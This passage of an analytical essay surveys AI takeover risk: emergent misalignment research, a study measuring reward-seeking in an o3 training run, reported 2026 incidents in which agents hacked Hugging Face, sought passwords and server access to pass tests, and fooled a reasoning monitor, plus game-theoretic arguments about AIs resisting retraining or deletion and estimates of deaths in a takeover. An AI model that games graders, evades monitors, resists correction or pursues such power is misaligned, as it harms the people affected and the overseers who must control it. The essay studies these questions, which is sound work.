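Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of code presented as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. One explanation is that training changes the character the model plays. Someone who quietly gives people unsafe code is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, so the model adopts those other traits as well.

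Nadaf found support for this in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, the model had a pattern of internal activity associated with reckless speakers. When Nadaf blocked that pattern during harmful training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results come from only one model, and blocking the pattern also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

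If faults spread like this, developers who get one kind of task slightly wrong in training could end up with a model that is badly wrong about much else. But good behaviour may spread in the same way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored a misaligned model's good behaviour by training it on just a few hundred harmless examples.

That repair may be less complete than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models could pass the standard tests, but misaligned answers returned when a question resembled the original coding data. Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than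 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% when it had to write its answers as code.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A model that pursues high scores will behave identically to one that pursues its developers' goals as long as the grader rewards behavior that serves those goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

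Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the model is guided by what its developers want, the first copy should keep the promise more often than the second. If it is guided by the score, the first copy should break the promise more often.

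The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model followed the grader both times. It was honest 91% of the time when it thought honesty would score well, so an ordinary honesty test with a good grader would have made it look better than the early model. On 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader also rose on average during training, though by different amounts. Højmark and colleagues also examined another model that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

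Because the run had no safety training, these numbers don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they show that ordinary training for ability can teach a model to pursue a high score, as the agents at OpenAI appeared to be doing when they attacked Hugging Face. METR did not investigate what caused those agents' behavior, so it is plausible but unproven that this kind of training did.

### The case for reassurance

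On a hopeful reading, these failures show that people can survive missing the alignment target. The agents were trying to pass a test or finish an exercise, and investigators found none that were trying to rule people. People discovered what had happened, published it and began to fix it. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

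Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, defended this general outlook before the 2026 incidents in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They argue that developers made language models much more controllable by releasing them, noticing problems and patching them, without finding a complete solution to alignment. They see no sharp line between AIs too weak to resist and AIs that nobody can stop. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to spend time in that middle range too.

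Barnett and colleagues dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence that present AI systems have alien motives. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that humans also blackmail, cheat and express antisemitism. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour as uninformative because developers train for it. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

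Carlsmith makes the milder complaint that pessimists count the cases in which AIs behave badly in new situations but not the many in which they behave well. He is right that the good cases are evidence, but it matters which ones people count. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only seven runs of this severity, or one in about 69 million, but models would have had both a reason and an opportunity to break into something in almost none of those transcripts. At OpenAI, by contrast, 533 agents were already using the message board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack.

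Serious misbehaviour was extremely rare overall but very common in a few situations that invited it. The situations that matter for humanity's survival are those in which an AI could take over the world. No AI has been in one, so there is no record of how an AI would behave there.

### The case for alarm

On the pessimistic reading, people survived these failures only because the systems were still weak. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, compares the Hugging Face attack with typical cheating six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make its work pass. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, relative to such cheating, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

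Cotra expects that within six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it and slowly gain control of the company's work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's AIs. Cotra calls the July attack a warning shot, meaning an accident serious enough to change what governments or developers do. Cotra fears that it may be the last clear one because later agents could hide their actions better.

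The "50%" figure is an impression, and the missing half includes the most important steps. The July agents made little effort to deceive people and, as Cotra says, were not following a long-term plan. But to pass a test, they looked for passwords, access to servers and allies. This is good evidence for part of the case for instrumental convergence, that agents will seek some power in pursuit of a mundane goal. It is very little evidence for the stronger claim, which Thorstad treats separately, that they will seek enough power to disempower humanity.

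People only partly caught and corrected the failures. On July 4, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI paused a number of tests, fixed a vulnerability and wiped the messages that agents had left there. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI was not aware its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. By then the attack had faded because a large share of the agents had stopped running at about the same moment the day before, for reasons METR doesn't know.

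Anthropic was also slow, discovering the Opus 4.6 incident in August, seven months after it happened. Its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. When it later tried new monitors on the records of the incidents, those that block actions as they happen worked reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because it treated the model's claim that nothing was real as true.

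People at both companies found out only after the damage was done. Finding out late is tolerable when a database has been stolen, but it doesn't help if the damage is irreversible. The agents' ordinary motives aren't much comfort either, because an agent that will attack a stranger's servers for a better score gives the stranger little weight, and greater ability alone would not change that. The harm in July was limited mostly by what the agents could do and how long they ran.

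One commenter on the METR report argues that impossible tasks are a standard way to provoke cheating, and that ExploitGym, which is full of them and where agents are also told to hack, should be retired. It is hopeful that developers can remove such tasks, but they will have a harder time being sure they have found them all, and real work will also include impossible tasks that nobody put there on purpose.

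### What would favour each reading

Barnett and colleagues are right that evidence doesn't support a theory if the opposite evidence would have fitted it equally well. The same reasoning applies to humanity's survival so far. Suppose humanity had a 99% chance of surviving the agents of 2026 under the pessimists' theory, and a 99.99% chance under the optimists' theory. Our survival should then shift the odds towards the optimists by a factor of only 1.01. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about superintelligence, and these agents were far from superintelligent.

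A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that some dangers can't appear until systems are very capable. A model that can't plan a long deception won't carry one out, even if it is inclined to deceive. Another commenter thinks the debate about alien motives misses the point, since a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish desires would also be dangerous. Both replies are sound, but pessimists should still say what they expect to see before superintelligence.

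Trends in how agents behave are more informative than the fact that people have survived so far. The hopeful reading gains support if more capable models misbehave less often in tempting situations that their developers never trained them on, especially when they have good reason to think nobody is watching. The fall from 80% to 30% is modest early evidence of this. In every case where the newer models caused harm, they had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world. The evidence would be stronger if agents began reporting one another to people, or if companies regularly stopped such incidents within minutes.

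The pessimistic reading would be better supported if each fix lasted only until the next generation of models, or if agents started hiding their actions from people as carefully as the July agents tried to hide them from a scorer. Cotra's forecast also gives a date, early 2027. If agents can sustain a hidden operation by then and thorough searches by outsiders find no attempt at one, that should count against the alarm, though less strongly because a successful operation would be hard to find.

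Good behaviour in ordinary tests can't show whether a model cares about what its developers intend or only about scoring well, because it would behave well in either case. The method of Højmark and colleagues is more useful because it changes what a model believes about the grader. They avoided stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that as a test and act on what it thought the testers wanted. Researchers could repeat the method on each new generation after full safety training and measure how much behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader. If that gap shrank, it would suggest that the models were coming to care about what their developers intend. If it widened, it would mean that their good behaviour increasingly depended on what they thought would be rewarded.

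## Whether an indifferent or slightly kind AI would leave humans alive

If precautions fail and an AI takes control of the world, whether people live depends on what the AI wants. Cappelen and colleagues argue that people could survive under an AI that was not a moral saint but had no reason to destroy them, which they call "AI indifference". Such an AI might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave humanity on Earth while it explored space.

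Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AIs will be like this, partly because they expect conflicts over company interests, scarce resources and control. They also argue that if an AI ignored people, developers would go on to build one they could use. They consider existing alignment methods weak, since the main one trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer, which does little to ensure that its goals carry over to new situations.

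Once an AI rules the world, developers can no longer replace it. If it ignored people completely and left for space, they could build a replacement, so people would get only a reprieve. An AI that stays may still see people as potential rivals, since they could build another superintelligence. Soares argues in his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing them looks easier than watching them all. One commenter replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using little energy compared with the person's body. If so, a very powerful AI has little to fear from people, though they would live under constant surveillance.

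### A reserve or an escape

Even if people are no threat to AIs, the two still compete for resources. Cappelen and colleagues describe two scenarios in which this competition might be mild enough for people to survive. In the first, AIs rule the Earth and let humanity live in something like a wildlife refuge. The AIs then give up only the resources that they could have put to better use. In the second, happier scenario, the AIs take over world government and otherwise leave people alone. Some people might worship them, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that religious believers don't think their lives are nightmarish, even if their gods act in ways they can't understand.

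In the second, people escape, perhaps by settling on Mars, living on spaceships that keep fleeing the AIs, or finding a planet where humans thrive and AIs break down. As more worlds are settled, the AIs may also have less reason to fight over any one of them.

Humanity would count as surviving if millions of people lived as they pleased under an AI government, but not if a few thousand were kept in an enclosure. Cappelen and colleagues similarly don't count an escape as survival if it leaves the population drastically reduced for thousands of years. Escaping to other planets also seems less promising than living under an AI government, because an AI that wanted those planets could probably reach them first. In both cases, people would depend on the AI being willing to leave them something.

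### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano replied to Soares that an AI would gain very little by killing humanity. He guessed that doing so would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. With so little to gain, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough for the AI to spare them.

An AI that left humans alive would have to give up some resources, including sunlight. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to leave a gap for the Earth. The Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with area πr², where r is the Earth's radius. At the Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight is spread over a sphere with area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore πr² ÷ (4πd²), or about one part in 2.2 billion with r at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres.

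Leaving humans alive would also delay the AI. Building as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so the AI would have to slow down or take more care. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Delay matters to an AI that wants resources from across the universe, because distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. Suppose, for illustration, that the resources within reach shrink steadily to nothing over ten billion years. The AI would then lose one part in ten billion of them from a year's delay, or one part in 120 billion from a month's.

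Let c be what the AI would give up by sparing humanity and w the value it places on humanity's survival, both as shares of everything it could gain. The AI spares people if w is greater than c. If c is one part in 120 billion, an AI that values humanity's survival at a billionth of the total would spare people, because w is 120 times c. A completely indifferent AI, for which w is zero, kills people if sparing them means giving up anything at all.

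Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the size of the solar system will not keep us safe. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is equivalent to about $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but he will not give it to a stranger just because he is rich. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect an AI to stop at a modest share of the sunlight, because if OpenAI built an AI that was content with a small solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

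None of this refutes Christiano, who agrees that something has to make the AI care. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and that most societies would spend far more to protect nature or respect gods that most people doubt exist.

An AI might also have to give up much more to spare humans than these figures imply. An AI that discounted the future by 10% a year would lose about 0.9% of what it wanted by waiting a month, roughly a billion times as much as a patient AI would lose. Competition could make the loss even larger. Suppose two equal AIs double their industry every month and eventually divide the available resources in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its rival ends up twice as large and its share falls from a half to a third, a bigger loss than a tiny amount of kindness would lead it to accept.

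### Caring about the right thing

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI in control would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, because it might care a little itself or others might reward it for sparing people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also argues that a misaligned AI with vast power would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, but the reasons it examines are self-interest and bargaining. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that training would produce such concern at only about 1%. These estimates are guesses, since nobody has observed a superintelligence.

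Christiano argues that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it, because the AI would have dealt with that civilisation and preferences form messily. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book. They argue that an AI with all human values at a low weight might give people a good life once its other desires were satisfied. An AI with only some human values might instead spend a billionth of the universe on something that merely resembles "free people getting what they want". In their examples, such an AI might grant every wish, including one for the end of humanity,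 build a paradise for nematode worms because it counts them as people and they are the most numerous animals, or govern humanity forever by the values of the 2020s.

An AI's other values could also distort a wish to preserve humanity. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that people campaign to save pandas while less attractive species die out. Many people would also change the screwworm fly if they could, because its larvae eat living animals from the inside. An AI might similarly preserve humans but remove loneliness or music from their lives.

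The AI might also prefer something that takes fewer resources than living people. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, while storing people as digital copies might take a trillionth. An option between these in resource use would be to boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Greenblatt counts a digital copy as survival only if the person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection. Soares says that if an AI replaced humanity with an improved imitation, he would count that as killing us.

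These examples suggest that slight concern would not produce a good future, but they are weaker evidence that it would not keep people alive. People who live for ever under the values of the 2020s have lost political control, but they may still choose their work and friends. The worst cases also involve an AI that pays little attention to people's objections. An AI that cared even slightly about what existing people want could learn that they don't want it to edit them, without a complete theory of a good human life.

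A commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI might leave humans alone because it respects the boundaries of any being that matters morally and already exists. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, and it would also leave a civilisation of octopuses alone. This is a specific thing to care about, as Soares says, but it is much simpler than the full set of human values. It is unclear whether training would produce this motive, or whether it would last as the AI changed itself.

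### Deaths in the takeover and deaths afterwards

An AI's concern for humans could save people after a takeover, but many could already have died by then. Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die on average, and the chance of human extinction is about 25%. He calls these rough guesses and bases them on three separate causes of death.

The largest cause is industrial expansion after the takeover, which he thinks has a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of humanity and a 15% chance of killing everyone. Small motives to spare people matter most here. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the AI has such motives and that they are enough. They might not be enough if the AI is impatient, caught in a race, or too badly organised to act on such a low priority. A second cause is an AI that actively wants people dead, or wants to change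 them so much that it amounts to death. This adds about a 4% chance of extinction.

The third cause is the takeover itself. If expansion doesn't wipe out humanity, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. An AI might release a disease to weaken resistance, or kill people afterwards to secure its power. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people. But an AI might spare people because it still needed human allies.

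A tiny amount of kindness offers almost no protection during an AI takeover. Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of what it stands to gain to keep people alive, but killing most of them would raise its chance of success from 98% to 99%. That percentage point is worth ten million times as much to the AI as what it would give up for them. It would hold back only if it cared about people a great deal or had a firm rule against killing them.

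Weaker AIs may be more dangerous in this one respect, since they are less able to win without killing people. Partial control may deter an AI from trying, but an AI that tries anyway may use more violent methods.

Christiano also thinks a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. In his reply to Soares, he says humanity would most likely die because of a war between AIs, in which each side may need to build quickly or seize what people have. He also worries about weak AIs that kill people to win, and about AIs with preferences that conflict with human survival. He thinks an AI could kill people for their resources out of pure indifference, but that this is less likely than any of the other causes.

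Soares thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage, so he doesn't expect long fights over resources. In that case slight kindness is more likely to save people, since an AI with no rivals or serious opposition can spare them while giving up very little. In Christiano's more gradual picture, AIs may be kinder but would have to give up more to spare people. These two differences push in opposite directions, which partly explains why the two men's estimates of the death toll differ less than their arguments do.

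Greenblatt's 25% estimate covers only literal extinction within 300 years of the takeover, so the chance of a catastrophe, which also includes near-extinction and loss of autonomy, is higher.

### When no single AI wins

The outlook is different if a misaligned superintelligence never gains control. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that humanity can survive one because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea, for example, has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. It might have ruled the world with its present weapons 200 years ago, but today it is poor, isolated and surrounded by stronger states.

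Barak imagines measuring intelligence in units of computing power, which people use for attack, defense and ordinary business. Superintelligence helps both attackers and defenders. As long as aligned AIs have far more computing power than misaligned ones, he expects them to discover dangerous technologies first and have time to prepare. These AIs would only have to comply reliably and reasonably with the rules people give them, not love humanity. He accepts that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, we would be doomed.

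One commenter doubts that the defenders would have enough time. Superintelligences might produce a century of new technology in five years, including many ways to kill everyone, and the defenders would have to stop all of them. If there were ten independent threats and a 95% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all ten would be only about 60%. A defence can also be possible in principle but out of reach, as deflecting an asteroid would have been in 1825. Barak replies that attackers' advantages are finite, and that he has in mind defenders who are far stronger than the attackers, as the United States is compared with North Korea but not with Russia.

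Another commenter points out that AIs are much more alike than people, because the most powerful one can copy itself. If training fails for one copy, it fails for the others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model, which gives this objection some support. A third commenter expects AIs from different companies to have quite different values. Barak's argument can therefore still hold if some AIs miss the target badly, as long as such misses are rare and the defenders don't share the same fault.

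### Alive, but without most of what people value

Some people think that only a very narrow range of AI goals would lead to a good future, but that a wider range of similar goals would lead an AI to care enough to keep people alive while denying them much of what they value.

The sceptical commenter on Greenblatt's notes describes how such an AI might choose. It loses one point for each living person it kills, gains 10 points from a star that people use as they like, and gains 1,000 from a star that it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as giving up eight million stars, so it would give up a great deal to avoid killing them. But it would give them only what they needed to stay alive, because it would score 990 points fewer for each star it let them use as they liked instead of using itself.

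Even if an AI kept humans alive and happy, Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a tragedy on a cosmic scale, with humanity in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars. Soares told Christiano that he had not thought much about which small futures for humanity were likely, because they matter so little compared with the loss of the universe. Another participant objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and that predicting death with near certainty misleads them if it is far from certain. Soares agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on, confined to the solar system with little technology, but he considers that outcome unlikely.

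The band also includes lives that many people would consider worse than death. An AI that values something about people might have a reason to keep them in cages, as the chatbot Mink does, whereas a completely indifferent AI has none. Moving an AI's values from indifference towards kindness could therefore make things worse for people before making them better.

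## Law, trade and bargaining with AIs that do not share human values

Most people don't depend on their neighbours' kindness. A baker who cares nothing for his customers still sells them bread instead of robbing them, because he makes money from selling and could be arrested for robbery. Robin Hanson thinks law and trade could protect people from AIs in a similar way. In his 2009 post *Prefer Law to Values*, he argues that having a law acceptable to both people and AIs matters more than AIs having the right values.

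### Retiring among strangers

Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place that had a use for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. They wouldn't look for a nation of short, stupid and sickly people, or compare surveys of national values.

Hanson would judge AIs in the same way. While they are not vastly more capable than people, he thinks we should want them to be able and law-abiding, so that they make good trading partners. Later, he expects people to have few skills to offer and, like pensioners who retire abroad, to mainly need their neighbours to respect their savings. He expects the world to be so rich by then that those savings would buy a comfortable life, though people would not be central to events.

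Protecting people through law depends on AIs using the same law to keep the peace among themselves. An AI then can't easily discard the rules that protect people without endangering its own property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already let people live with others who look, talk and act differently, as long as those others are similar enough to use the same methods.

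*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, says that a creature able to steal property would seem to gain by doing so if the property is worth more to it than the cost of stealing plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. Suppose a person's land is worth 100 to an AI, and the person grows food there worth 5 to it. Theft pays if stealing costs the AI less than 95. As AIs become more efficient, what people produce matters less, and nearly all their protection has to come from the cost of breaking the law. The reply's author at first expected law to protect people only while AIs were about as weak as humans, but later became somewhat more hopeful.

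Another reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that trade is a poor substitute for shared values. People gain a lot by trading with the world economy, but they would gain far more if it were aimed above all at pleasing them. That is a good reason to want AIs with human values, but it doesn't show that people need such AIs to survive.

### Why both sides might strike first

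Hanson imagines a law that includes AIs, whereas existing law treats them as property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that treating AIs as property makes violent conflict likely. A company would rather own an AI that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it will delete or retrain the second. Courts and police would support the company. An AI that wants to keep pursuing its own goals therefore has a reason to resist its owner and anyone who would help its owner.

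Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
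| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. So whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium, the only outcome where neither side could gain by changing its choice alone. Both sides end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

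The result depends only on the order of the payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 2,500 instead of 5,000, perhaps because war destroyed more, mutual peace would be stable too. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose that when humans exploit the AI and it obeys, such a right moves 1,500 points from humans to the AI, leaving it with 1,500 and them with 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 before any transfer, instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. The AI would need at least 1,000 to obey, so humans would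 get at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone.

The AI might also doubt that the right would last. Humans lose whatever the AI gains from it, so they would be tempted to take the right away, especially if they expected the AI to become stronger later.

### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. An AI could then trade with people, for example by designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals.

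Without enforceable contracts, each such exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma, because a buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying. A court that makes the buyer pay removes that temptation, and each side then gains three points per exchange in the model.

A contract not to attack wouldn't work in the same way, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Small contracts can avoid this problem by making peace valuable. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001 points, slightly more than it could get by attacking a peaceful opponent.

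| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | 5,001 / 5,001 |

Mutual trade is now an equilibrium, because a side that switched to attacking would lose a point. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because if humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by offering to trade. Each side therefore wants to trade only if it is confident enough that the other will.

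The more trade is worth, the less confident a side has to be that the other will trade. Let V be the value of trade to each side and q the chance that the other side trades. Attacking is worth 1,000 + 4,000q on average, and trading is worth Vq, so trading is better if q is greater than 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000).

| Exchanges | Value of trade to each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
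| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

So the point at which trade becomes a better option than attack is still dangerous, because a tiny doubt about the other side is enough to start a war. Partly for this reason, Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could exploit weak AIs at little risk, so giving up that chance by granting them rights would be a believable sign that people intend to trade.

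The calculation also assumes that the AI is patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000 points, which is less than 5,000. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange.

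A chance that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last, trade is again worth only 3,000 on average. If both sides know when the last exchange will come, each has a reason to attack at that point, which gives the other a reason to attack sooner. For trade to prevent an attack, the AI therefore has to expect people to be useful to it for a very long time.

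### What people could sell

At first, people would have plenty to offer AIs, since people own nearly all the computers, land and power stations. But once AIs had bought as much of these as they wanted, people would have only their work to sell.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people's work could be valuable even to an AI that does every job better. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to spend an hour on it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to look after its servers, so that it could use all its chips to look for primes.

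Whether an AI would gain by hiring people depends on what it is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can gain by hiring them. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and let people starve.

The wage might also be too low to live on. Suppose an AI could do a person's daily work by diverting chips that would otherwise earn it $1. The AI won't pay the person more than $1, even if a day's food costs $5. Economists call the accountant's position a comparative advantage. It ensures that some exchange would benefit both sides, but not that the worker can afford to eat. People who earned too little would have to live on what they own, like Hanson's pensioners.

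### One AI or many

Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player, but there may be many AIs with different goals. Cappelen and colleagues, in their reply to the philosopher Leonard Dung, give a simple model of why that might be safer.

Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If only one exists, people have a 10% chance of surviving, because they survive only if it is aligned. If there are many, about 10% of them will be aligned. Provided the AIs bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones get about 10% of all resources, and humanity survives with that share.

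On average, people get a tenth of the resources either way, but a certain tenth is very different from a 10% chance of everything. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that each extra bit adds less than the one before. The gamble is then worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the certain tenth is worth √0.1, or about 0.32. Only someone who valued ten galaxies exactly ten times as much as one would be indifferent. Anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive should strongly prefer many AIs.

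Cappelen and colleagues list three ways in which this result could fail:

- The AIs might fight. Suppose the chance of war is 50%, and people survive only 2% of such wars because the aligned AIs are heavily outnumbered. Humanity's chance is then 51%, which is still much better than 10%. War would have to be more than about 92% likely to remove the advantage.
- Destroying humanity might be easy even with aligned AIs around. If nine misaligned groups each had an independent 20% chance of doing it, people would survive 13% of the time. At 30% each, they would survive only 4% of the time, and a single AI would be safer.
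- Aligned AIs might be weaker, because making an AI safe could make it less capable. If each had half the bargaining power of a misaligned AI, together they would get about 5% of the resources instead of 10%.

Aligned AIs' weakness does more damage if it also slows their growth. Suppose misaligned AIs double their resources every year while aligned ones increase theirs by 80%. The aligned share falls from 10% to under 4% in ten years and to about 0.06% in fifty. That might still be enough to keep people alive, but only if the stronger AIs keep bargaining with the aligned ones as they become less important.

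The model also needs the AIs to succeed or fail separately. If they are all copies of one model, having many doesn't help.

### When none of the many shares your values

In the model, some of the AIs are on humanity's side. Carlsmith considers what happens if none are. He says he has found no strong argument for the common feeling that a future shaped by many agents would be less bleak than one shaped by a single misaligned AI, even if no agent shared human values.

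If each agent took a share of the universe and optimised it as hard as it could, one might fill its share with paperclips, another with staples and a third with drawing pins. Somebody who values none of these would be no better off than if everything had become paperclips. Having more agents makes it more likely that one of them shares your values, but if even a small difference is enough to ruin the result, that agent's values would have to match yours exactly, which remains unlikely.

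Carlsmith considers two other possibilities. Rivals might stop each agent from pushing its values to the extreme, or constant interaction between agents might produce something healthier. He finds the second idea worth exploring but can't explain why the result would be good for someone whose values no agent represents. One reader of his essay suggests that agents might value letting others run their own part of the world, in which case their other values would matter much less.

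He questions how good such a future would be. For survival, it matters more whether people are among the parties that hold property and make bargains. If they are, they can spend their share on what they value, whatever the AIs do with the rest.

### AIs that no longer need the law

An AI has a selfish reason to obey the law only if it gains something from it. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, traced the value of law to human weaknesses. People can't remember or process much information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. They might still need a way to settle real conflicts of interest, but it might not resemble courts and contracts, and it might not include people.

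Salib and Goldstein accept a version of this objection. They expect rights to make a difference only for AIs of moderate power, which could do great damage but might lose a war with people. People can control weaker AIs without giving them rights. A much stronger AI would have nothing to fear from people and nothing to buy from them. If the first AI considered for rights is that strong, Salib and Goldstein write, people are dead whether or not they grant it rights.

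They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, because war is wasteful. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning. War is then worth 40% to each side, which leaves 20% to share if they make peace. Now suppose the AI is 99% sure to win. War is worth about 79% to the AI and less than 1% to people, but peace still saves 20%, so a deal could leave people with about 1% to 21%.

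Even a much less destructive war might be worth avoiding for an AI. If Christiano is right that killing humanity would add at most a billionth to an AI's resources, a war that destroyed a millionth of them would lose the AI at least a thousand times what it gained. To come out ahead, the AI would have to kill people using almost no resources, and before they could destroy anything. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could increase the AI's losses with a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could disable such a system beforehand, though MIRI would presumably expect it to.

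Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI become a very powerful one, because it could spend its earnings on computers, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. These duties would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and would require them to disclose what they use their computers for. Salib and Goldstein also advise against giving AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves, since an AI that can copy itself freely could soon outnumber people.

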